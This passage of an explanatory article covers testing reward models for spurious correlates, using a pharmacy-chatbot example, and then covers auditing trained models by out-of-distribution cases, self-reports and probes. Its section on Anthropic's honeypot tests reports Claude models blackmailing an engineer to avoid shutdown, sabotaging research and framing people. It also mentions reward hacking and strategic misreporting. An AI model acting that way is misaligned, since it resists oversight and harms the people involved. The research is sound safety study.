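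The poor result in *JudgmentBench* may be due to its particular rubrics, which Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied ready-made. Written criteria worked well for law in Spangher and colleagues' study, where the researchers searched for criteria that predicted verdicts. The *JudgmentBench* result is therefore better evidence against using an untested rubric than against writing down legal standards.

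The quality levels were also artificial. The instructions raised or lowered six qualities together, including depth, precision and completeness, whereas a real answer may be thorough but imprecise. Nagl objects that real answers also differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Yang and colleagues tested answers with mixed strengths, and comparisons kept a similar lead, but GPT-5.4 rather than lawyers made those judgments.

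Length is the most serious complication. The better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues had 12 lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, but now preferred it only 43.7% of the time.

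If the excellent answer first gained as much from being longer as it later lost from being shorter, length accounts for half of this drop, or about 13 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of the original advantage over chance, which was about 20 points, was therefore associated with length. That share is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. It also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them.

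Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice showed the smallest advantage from comparisons over rubrics, favouring the better answer in 55.7% of comparisons and 50.6% of judgments made with rubrics. This is another reason for caution about the idea that comparisons work mainly by capturing expertise lawyers can't put into words, since the most experienced lawyers might then be expected to benefit most. The evidence is weak because there were only seven lawyers in this group.

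Length can't explain a similar result for paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than from scores (0.697). The experts made far more comparisons, but the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments. However, the experts gave each quality an overall score rather than using a rubric of specific criteria, and closer agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

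The comparisons couldn't show how good a painting was, because the best of a poor group still wins. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the scores the experts agreed on fixed and used comparisons to place the other paintings around them. The same limit matters for medical advice, because a rater can prefer one of two answers even when both are unsafe.

### Which record to keep

The developer should keep a rubric when an answer has to meet a standard regardless of how it compares with other answers, or when someone may ask why an answer failed. The painkiller rule is a good example. People can check each part of a rubric, and the developer can change one part without collecting all the ratings again. The developer should start using the rubric only after it has passed the held-out test.

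Raw comparisons are a better record than written rules when raters agree on which answer is better but nobody can write rules that reproduce their choices. Telling a sincere question from a perfunctory one may be such a case. Before training on these comparisons, the developer should check whether length or some other surface feature predicts the choices, and add pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

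For most projects it makes sense to keep both the rubric and the comparisons. Raters can first mark whether each answer meets the required criteria, then compare the answers that pass and choose the ones they prefer. This may not make the rankings more accurate. On four US law exams that Nagl discusses, an LLM that compared answers using a rubric did no better than one that used the rubric to score them. But checking the criteria first stops a pleasant but unsafe answer from being ranked first, and the comparisons can still help find rules that the rubric leaves out.

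If the developer changes the rubric, she should keep the old version and rescore every answer the change affects. The raters' comparisons don't depend on the rubric's wording, so she can use any that didn't prompt the change to test whether the new version predicts their choices better than the old one.

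## Testing a trained model on cases where the rule and its visible signs conflict

Suppose the developer has trained a reward model on the pharmacists' comparisons. She would normally test it by counting how often it agrees with the raters on held-out pairs. A high score means the model predicts ratings well, but it could do that by spotting the question about other medicines or the phrase "ask your pharmacist".

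### Two models with similar scores

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 held-out pairs, one answer in each pair follows the rule by asking about other medicines and the other breaks it. The phrase appears only in the answer that follows the rule in 950 pairs, and only in the answer that breaks it in the other 50. These 50 are conflict cases because the rule and its visible sign point to different answers. The raters try to follow the rule but choose the answer that breaks it in 10% of pairs in each group.

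| Ratings the model agrees with | Phrase accompanies the rule (950) | Conflict cases (50) | All pairs (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the rule | 855 (90%) | 45 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Model that follows the phrase | 855 (90%) | 5 (10%) | 860 (86%) |

If *c* is the share of conflict cases and *e* is the raters' error rate, the difference in overall accuracy is

$$\text{gap} = c\,(1-2e)$$

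which is 0.05 × 0.8, or four percentage points, in this example. With ten conflict cases per thousand pairs it would be 0.8 points. With none it would be zero, however many pairs the developer tested.

She also has only one model, so she sees only one row of the table. A score of 86% wouldn't worry her, because a model that followed the rule perfectly would get the same score if the raters made mistakes 14% of the time. She could estimate their error rate by repeating some cases, but a few dozen repeats are too few to distinguish 10% from 14%. The 50 conflict cases are enough for her to tell which kind of model she has. The 95% confidence interval for agreement on them is 79% to 96% for the rule-following model and 4% to 21% for the phrase-following model.

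A few conflict cases in the training data may not be enough to teach the model the rule, because the phrase is easier to detect than the question. If the model can tell which answer asks the question in only 85% of pairs, it will predict more ratings correctly by using the phrase, which points to the right answer in 95%. A model trained to predict as many ratings as possible will then rely on the phrase when the two disagree.

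More data of the same kind won't fix this. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an irrelevant feature can gain influence. It may be more common in preferred answers, or it may accompany a feature that matters and receive some of the weight that feature should get. Both depend on how the pairs were produced, not on how many there are. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a 2026 paper on learning rewards for robots, reports that standard methods improved slightly with more comparisons and then plateaued, because the extra examples reinforced their reliance on spurious features.

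### Writing the missing cases

Conflict cases rarely occur naturally, so the developer has to write her own. She starts by listing suspected correlates of the rule. These can come from interviews with the raters, a statistical search of their ratings, and known problems such as length, formatting, flattery and a confident tone.

A feature that predicts the ratings may still have no influence on the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether two text classifiers relied on superficial word patterns, which earlier research had shown could be enough for a model to score well. In the standard collection of sentence pairs used to train both models, the word "never" makes the odds that one sentence contradicts the other 2.86 times as high. They tested ten such features by editing them out, and confirmed that one model relied on nine and the other on six. In a similar test on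 film reviews, the models relied on none of the features that correlated with the labels.

To test the phrase, the developer writes four versions of an answer to the same question:

| | Contains the phrase | Doesn't contain the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks about other medicines** | "Are you taking anything else, including cold remedies? If not, try paracetamol. Ask your pharmacist if it doesn't help." | "Are you taking anything else, including cold remedies? If not, try paracetamol. Let me know if it doesn't help." |
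| **Doesn't ask** | "Headaches like this are common and usually pass quickly. You could try paracetamol. Ask your pharmacist if it doesn't help." | "Headaches like this are common and usually pass quickly. You could try paracetamol. Let me know if it doesn't help." |

Two versions in the same row or column form a counterfactual pair, because they differ in only one of the two features. The top right and bottom left versions form a conflict case. The sentence about headaches being common keeps the answers in the bottom row about as long as those in the top row. Without that sentence, a preference for the top row could just be a preference for longer answers.

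Next, she shows the pairs to pharmacists who don't know which feature she is testing. They say what differs between the answers in each pair and whether the difference makes one better advice. If they notice a difference she didn't intend, she rewrites the pair or drops it. A pharmacist might point out that "let me know" implies a follow-up that a chatbot can't always provide.

The reward model then scores all four versions for each of 100 different questions. The results below are invented.

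| Pair | What the model prefers | Share of 100 pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer asks, the other has the phrase | The answer that asks | 38% | 29–48% |
| Both have the phrase, one asks | The answer that asks | 81% | 72–87% |
| Neither has the phrase, one asks | The answer that asks | 74% | 65–82% |
| Both ask, one has the phrase | The answer with the phrase | 88% | 80–93% |
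| Neither asks, one has the phrase | The answer with the phrase | 90% | 83–94% |

This model has learned both the rule and the phrase. It usually prefers the answer that asks when the phrase is in both answers or neither, but when the rule and the phrase conflict, it more often prefers the answer with the phrase. A test without conflicting pairs would miss this, and an average of the five rows would hide it, so the developer should report each row separately. The intervals also assume that the 100 questions are independent, and 100 rewordings of one headache question would give her much less information.

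Testing every combination of the rule and five suspected correlates would take 64 versions of each answer. Testing each correlate separately with the rule takes only 12, since all five tests can share the two versions without any correlate. The smaller design would miss a phrase that influences the model only in long answers.

The developer should also test the chatbot she trains with the reward model. The chatbot may be relying on a cue in the user's message. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learn to use a tool, such as web search, when a question contains an irrelevant cue. An agent may search the web for a mathematics problem, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so training that rewards only correct answers doesn't discourage the habit. The researchers detect it by comparing what an agent does on the same question with and without the cue. A pharmacy chatbot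 might ask about other medicines only when someone writes "tablets", and the developer could check for this by replacing the word with "something".

### Measuring how far a score moves

Counting which answer the model prefers treats a tiny difference in score the same as a large one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure the size of the effect as well. They take a preference pair, remove a surface feature from the preferred answer and leave the rejected answer alone. If $R$ is the reward model's score, the margins before and after the edit are

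$$m = R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected}), \qquad m' = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{rejected})$$

The *margin change* is $|m - m'|$. A *preference flip* occurs when $m'$ is negative, meaning that the model now scores the rejected answer higher.

Suppose an answer that asks about other medicines and contains the phrase scores 2.0, and the rejected answer scores 0.5. Without the phrase, the preferred answer scores 0.2. The margin falls from 1.5 to −0.3, so the margin change is 1.8 and the preference flips. If the score had fallen only to 1.9, the model would have been slightly sensitive to the phrase, but the ranking would not have changed. The formula also counts a flip when the model had already ranked the pair wrongly before the edit, so those pairs need to be left out to measure what the edit changed.

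Liu and colleagues recalculate these measures throughout training and use them to decide how much the model learns from each pair. A pair's weight is one minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1. Sensitivity combines the average margin change with a penalty for flips. If the pharmacy developer added an edit that deletes the phrase, many of the 950 pairs in which the phrase accompanies the rule might fall to the minimum weight. The 50 conflict cases would keep their full weight because their preferred answers don't contain the phrase, so their share of the total weight could rise from 5% to about a third.

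The researchers tested this on RM-Bench, a collection of paired answers. In its hard cases, presentation tends to favour the worse answer.

| Reward model | Easy cases, ordinary training | Easy cases, DynaCF | Hard cases, ordinary training | Hard cases, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 91.3% | 91.1% | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 90.3% | 90.4% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

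The gains on hard cases were substantial, and performance on easy ones hardly changed. But random choice would get 50% of the hard pairs right. The smaller model, which had been misled by presentation before, now did no better than chance, and the larger one did only slightly better. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the larger model's overall score rose by 0.1 points.

When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, when the smaller model hadn't yet learned which features to rely on, it did worse on hard cases than with ordinary training (38.5%). For the same reason, a developer should run her tests on the finished model and repeat them after any further training.

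### Adding a feature and taking it away

An edit can change a score for reasons unrelated to the intended feature, so it helps to test both adding and removing the feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two answers that a reward model has scored. To explain the difference in scores, a language model proposes a behaviour that only the higher-scoring answer shows, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". Another model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

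One of their examples uses the question "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring answer was muddled and didn't say at the start that cattle can't fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scoring answer began by saying that cattle can't fly, and moving this to the end lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

The researchers also used the test results to train the model that proposes explanations. For one reward model, 48% of the trained model's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of those from an older method with a fixed list of features. A pass isn't conclusive, because if an edit were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a quarter of the explanations tested this way would pass by luck. A developer can guard against this by testing the same explanation on many pairs.

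### When an edit changes too much

In another of He and colleagues' examples, which at first looks like the pharmacy rule, the proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that invite the user to say what kind of wave they mean. Adding such a question raised one answer's score from −4.16 to −1.69. But the edit also removed an irrelevant sentence, "Are there water waves on the moon?", and its removal may account for some of the gain. Removing a similar invitation from the other answer lowered its score only from 4.63 to 4.31. Both results pass the test, but the smaller change is probably closer to the effect of the invitation itself.

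Automatic checks may not catch problems like this. In a separate check of 50 pairs, two language models rated whether RewardExplainer's edits changed only what they should. The average marks were above 9 out of 10, but one of the models had also written the edits. DynaCF's edits follow fixed rules and, for ordinary conversation, must overlap at least 55% with the original wording. An edit that deleted the question about other medicines could easily meet that requirement. For medical advice, the only safe check is to have an expert read both versions.

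Language models also tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting twice. A model first rewrites an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. If rewriting also corrects a spelling mistake, the correction should appear in both versions and not affect the comparison. The method doesn't help if adding jargon also makes the answer less accurate.

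### Features that are partly legitimate

The phrase "ask your pharmacist" doesn't affect the raters' judgments, but length and formatting often do. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 100 pairs for each of five features, with three judgments per pair, and compared their choices with those of four reward models. The models disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time across the five features, and over 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness.

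The reward models chose the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs. That rate alone doesn't show a serious bias, because people preferred lists about as often, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of these pairs. The models disagreed with people more often about jargon. In a sample of the models' training data, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turned such slight imbalances into much stronger preferences. However, the test answers had exaggerated features, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in advice about exercise, so the models might disagree with people less often over ordinary answers.

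The developer should test useful additions and padding separately, because a single comparison of longer and shorter answers would mix the effects of the two. She could lengthen one answer by giving the maximum daily dose and another by repeating that paracetamol may help. A model that has learned the pharmacists' standard should prefer the longer version of the first answer but not of the second.

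If every rater is influenced by a feature that shouldn't count, their choices can't reveal the mistake. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can separate spurious features from legitimate ones without knowing in advance which are spurious. One condition is that no spurious feature influences every rater, because the algorithm couldn't distinguish such a feature from a real standard. So if all the pharmacists choose padded answers, the developer has to show them the pattern and ask whether they endorse it.

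### Correlates nobody suspected

The two-by-two design tests only the features on the developer's list. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to extend such lists automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks a text for the pattern. They keep patterns that predict the labels in one part of the data and again in another, then look at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. If the trained model wrongly predicts that label more often there than in examples without the pattern, they edit the pattern out and measure how the prediction changes.

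This follows the same logic as the pharmacy test, using conflict cases from real data to decide which edits are worth making. The method can find a repeated word or an unusual ratio of lengths, but a perfunctory tone would be hard to detect with a one-line program. He and colleagues can cover more features because they describe them in ordinary language. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, they identified six suspicious preferences, including restating the user's own details, using more assertive wording ("you should expect" in place of "you can expect") and adding precise-looking confidence figures.

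Neither method can show that a list of correlates is complete, so the developer should also read the conflict cases that the model still gets wrong after she has accounted for the known ones. If most of the preferred answers in those cases mention a brand name, for instance, she has a new feature to test.

### Training on pairs that break the link

The most direct fix is to add training pairs in which the visible sign no longer predicts the rating. Bharadwaj and colleagues added an unwanted feature to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original preferred answers. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall performance on a general benchmark barely changed.

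| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | +3.8 |
| Structure (lists) | +4.7 |

Before this training, the models preferred lists as much as people did and favoured sycophantic answers less often. Training them against both features moved them further from people's preferences. If a feature always appears in the losing answer of a training pair, the model learns that the feature is bad, when the developer may want it to learn that the feature doesn't matter. For example, a model shouldn't penalise "Ask your pharmacist", because it is often good advice.

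Ties avoid this problem. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in the correlate, and the developer labels each one as the winner half the time. If *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, the average loss on a tie is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the two scores together. Training has no effect on ties that the model already scores equally, so Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest score differences. The pharmacy developer has already measured these differences by testing pairs that differ only in the phrase, but she should write new pairs for training and keep the original ones for testing.

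Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, also pointed to it in the training data. In the test data, these details pointed to the worse hotel. With 500 selected ties added to its training data, the model chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time, and 74.6% of the time with 500 random ties. In a second task, the number of emojis usually indicated the safer answer during training but the less safe one in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

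In both tasks, the researchers knew exactly which details were irrelevant and could change them without affecting anything else. They don't address how to write reliable ties for ordinary text. Liu and colleagues' experiments give another reason for caution. When they used their edited answers as additional preference pairs for training, as well as to set weights, the average score across three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4. Their edits came from fixed rules, and pairs checked by experts might do better.

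Any repair that adds training data should also be compared with adding the same amount of ordinary data. He et al. made this comparison when they trained three reward models to resist the suspicious preferences they had found. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models can be exploited through such preferences.

| Reward model | Before | After extra ordinary data | After targeted data |
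|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The targeted data did best each time, but ordinary data produced at least 60% of the improvement. Without the middle column, a reader would have credited the whole improvement to the targeted pairs.

### Changing how the reward model learns

Other repairs change the training method and need fewer new pairs or none. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which divides the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor estimates the raters' preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make this predictor fail. This is meant to keep irrelevant features, such as length, in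 the part not used for the reward. Training also limits how much information the part used for the reward can carry.

Their test resembles the pharmacy example. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. So when only one answer in a pair had these words, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the words to 30% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the phrase no longer helped predict which answer was preferred.

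| Reward model | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM, which only limits the information | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

The standard model's result is about what one would expect if it chose the answer with the phrase whenever only one answer had it. If the researchers added the phrase to each test answer independently, this was the case in 42% of pairs. A model that chose this way in those pairs, and did as well as before on the rest, would be right about 62% of the time.

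CausalRM lost only 1.7 points, although its training didn't specify which phrase to ignore. It isn't obvious why, because making the unused part useless for predicting preferences doesn't by itself keep the phrase out of the part that determines the reward. The limit on information probably helps, since InfoRM lost less than the standard model, but a limit could also remove a rare rule. The experiment shows only that the method can resist one planted phrase of this strength, not that it can distinguish phrases from rules in general, so the pharmacy developer would still need her conflict cases.

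The benefit did carry over to models trained with these rewards. After training with CausalRM, a language model solved 74.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% after training with the standard reward model. Another method, GoalRM, reached 72.5%.

A developer who can name the correlates can also penalise the reward model when its scores rise or fall with them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) does this for several features at once. On RM-Bench, the resulting model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. But the penalised model was right on only 46.9% of the hard cases, about the same as a leading reward model without the penalty (46.6%). Some other cue, perhaps formatting, may still have skewed its scores. The features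 measured also included creativity and helpfulness, which a developer would normally want a model to reward.

Raters' own reasons can also help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses a short explanation of each choice to steer the reward towards the feature the rater mentioned. It also tests the method with explanations for only a quarter or half of the pairs, which would reduce the cost of collecting them. But if a rater gives a plausible reason that played no part in her choice, the method will steer the model towards the wrong feature.

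For the pharmacy phrase, ties are probably the best repair to try first. The developer knows the correlate, the pharmacists can confirm that it makes no difference, and she doesn't want the model to avoid it. She should then repeat the whole two-by-two test with new questions and with variants such as "have a word with your pharmacist", because a model that has stopped rewarding the original three words may still reward the same advice when it is phrased differently.

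## Checking a trained model in unfamiliar situations and from the inside

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot, trained with the repaired reward model, now gets every conflict case right. Those cases were all about headaches, because the pharmacists had only compared answers about headaches. The chatbot may have learned to ask about other medicines only before it recommends a painkiller. If someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure wants a decongestant for a blocked nose, it may suggest one without asking what else she takes. The developer can look for gaps like this by testing the chatbot in situations unlike its training data, asking it to describe its own rule, or examining the network itself.

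### Training on the test, and training on something else

Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude models. In one set of tests, a model plays an AI agent with a strong goal and has the option of achieving it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) call these tests honeypots in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

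The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Choosing the transcripts by scores from Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse, probably because the reward model hadn't learned what good behaviour looks like in such situations. The researchers then had the AI write answers under extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training on the answers. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just avoiding the bad option.

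Another dataset contained no honeypots. In it, a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
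| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues give the last figure as zero in their introduction, but they also say that leaving out one step made it 19 times as high, or 19%, which implies that it was about 1%.

The last two rows look equally good, but the results differed on an automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the honeypots brought no improvement on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

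Even there, the researchers changed both the situation and the advice, which Claude had rewritten to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the model took the unethical option 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Changing the situation was therefore not enough, and the quality of the reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more. This is a reason for the pharmacy developer to have pharmacists explain in their sample answers why they ask about other medicines.

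Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the honeypots. In the largest version, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

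Such documents can also change what a model learns from demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different descriptions of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them all in the same way, and the models could end up with different values. The demonstrations fitted more than one set of values, just as the pharmacists' ratings fitted both the question and the phrase.

Other alignment training may carry over less well. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and found that demonstrations of good behaviour alone were often not enough. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

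### A rule that spreads too far

Training can also teach a rule that is too broad. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version imitated recipes that used substitutes, and another was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. When asked which ingredients it would use, the model avoided all five for about 90% of new dishes, up from 4%.

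Agarwal then asked the model what a professional chef would use in the traditional dish. Before training, the model named at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time. That rate fell to 36% after imitation and 14% after training with the reward. The model had learned something closer to "don't mention garlic" than "don't cook with garlic". Rewarding it for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes and naming them in a chef's didn't fix this, because it went back to using them nearly everywhere.

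The pharmacy audit therefore needs situations where the rule applies in an unfamiliar form and others where it doesn't apply at all.

| Situation | What a good response would do |
|---|---|
| Someone wants a herbal remedy to help her sleep | Ask what medicines she takes |
| A father asks about his daughter's fever | Ask what his daughter has taken, not what he takes |
| The chatbot is filling an online order for paracetamol, and the basket already contains a cold remedy | Check whether the remedy also contains paracetamol |
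| A student asks how paracetamol works | Explain it, without asking about the student's medicines |

Pharmacists should judge these cases before the chatbot sees them. If they disagree about the herbal remedy, the developer has found a gap in the rule rather than a fault in the model. Someone who didn't write the training data should write the audit, and the developer should never train the chatbot on the audit.

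If the chatbot makes no mistakes in 100 independent cases, its error rate in situations of that kind could still be as high as about 3%. The test doesn't measure its error rate in kinds of situations that nobody thought to include.

### Asking a model for its own weights

Asking the chatbot what rule it follows takes much less work than writing an audit. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such answers are by training models on preferences they had set themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights never appeared in the training data.

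The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before this training, the models' answers to the same questions were almost unrelated to the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the result.

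A correlation of 0.54 is still too low to rely on any single reported weight. If both sets of weights roughly followed a bell curve around zero, about a third of the reports would have the wrong sign, for example describing a preference for high ceilings as a preference for low ones. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best results for people reporting their own weights.

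This training also improved reports about decisions for which the researchers had not taught the models any preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. That result is harder to interpret, because common sense about what a character would want from a breakfast cereal could shape both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose in a certain way may instead have made them more likely to describe themselves that way.

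### Descriptions that would fit any model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' self-descriptions without first teaching the models anything. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict its own behaviour. In one evaluation, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject. The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's actual pattern of behaviour.

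| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

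A model's account of itself was no better than its account of AI in general. Nisbett and Bellows found much the same in people, whose explanations of their own judgments resembled outsiders' guesses. The models also described themselves more favorably than AI in general, predicting rates 9 to 15 percentage points lower for themselves where a high rate would be harmful.

Blandfort and Pawar's result is compatible with Plunkett's because Plunkett and colleagues asked about the weights behind one kind of choice at a time, such as choosing a flat, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across very different situations. A rule that a chatbot should follow with every customer is more like the second case.

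Self-descriptions can still reveal large changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through training described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training corrected them. The researchers recommend asking models to describe themselves as a supplement to behavioural tests, but warn that a model might misreport strategically. Models tend to describe themselves too favourably, so an admission of a fault deserves more attention than a denial.

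In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe what fine-tuning has changed in it. They make many small changes to the model with known effects, then use these to train an add-on that developers can attach to other fine-tuned versions of the same model. In early demonstrations, models with the add-on accurately reported their hidden behaviours. This could help a developer who doesn't know what to ask about, though she would still need to check the descriptions against the model's behaviour.

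### Stating a rule without following it

Agarwal's untrained model is the clearest example of a model correctly naming banned ingredients without having learned to avoid them. One prompt falsely stated that the model had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones it wouldn't use. The model named at least one of the five banned ingredients 65% of the time, although only 4% of its dishes contained none of the five. The banned ingredients included butter and sugar, which people often avoid, so the model could have guessed them.

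The trained models avoided the ingredients but named one in answer to this prompt only about 19% of the time. When asked to list what they would use and then what they would avoid, they named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training data didn't help. But the models' answers about which ingredients they would use correctly predicted whether each of the five would appear in their recipes 88% of the time. The models could describe their behaviour but not list their prohibitions, perhaps because training had taught them not to produce those words.

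A model can also learn a rule as a fact about someone else rather than as its own view. After training on the constitution, Kutasov's models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Models that knew the constitution better resorted to blackmail less often, but a larger or better set of documents could have improved both their knowledge and their behavior without one causing the other.

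If the pharmacy chatbot says it always asks about other medicines, it may be repeating standard health advice. The developer should put the same question to the model as it was before training, since only a difference between the two answers could come from the training. She should also ask about details that nobody would guess, such as how many days of painkiller use count as frequent. Even a correct answer of "15 days" wouldn't show that the chatbot counts the days in a real conversation. To find out, she needs to test it with one customer who has taken ibuprofen on 14 days and another who has taken it on 16.

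### Looking for the rule inside the network

As a language model reads a text, it computes numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from them. Agarwal trained probes to predict, before the model had written a recipe, which of the five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65% for making the same guess for every ingredient.

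But the model left out heavy cream in 94% of recipes and garlic in only 19%. Guessing from each ingredient's rate alone, without knowing the dish, would be right 77.4% of the time. The probe beat that by 6.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from soy sauce and sugar. Even this gain may have come from detecting the cuisine rather than the ban, since a Scandinavian salmon dish wouldn't contain soy sauce anyway.

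Earlier work ran into similar difficulties. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recover the feedback that small models had received in training. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate at telling texts that deserved good feedback from those that deserved bad feedback. But the texts were contrasting rewrites, such as a harmless and a toxic version of the same passage, and a model might represent that difference without any feedback training. When the probes had to recover the exact reward for individual words, the rank correlation with the true rewards was below 0.1 for all three models.

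A probe can find only what the researcher has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, can instead break down a model's activations into thousands of features without labels. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. It reads an answer, switches on a small share of its features and adds up their contributions:

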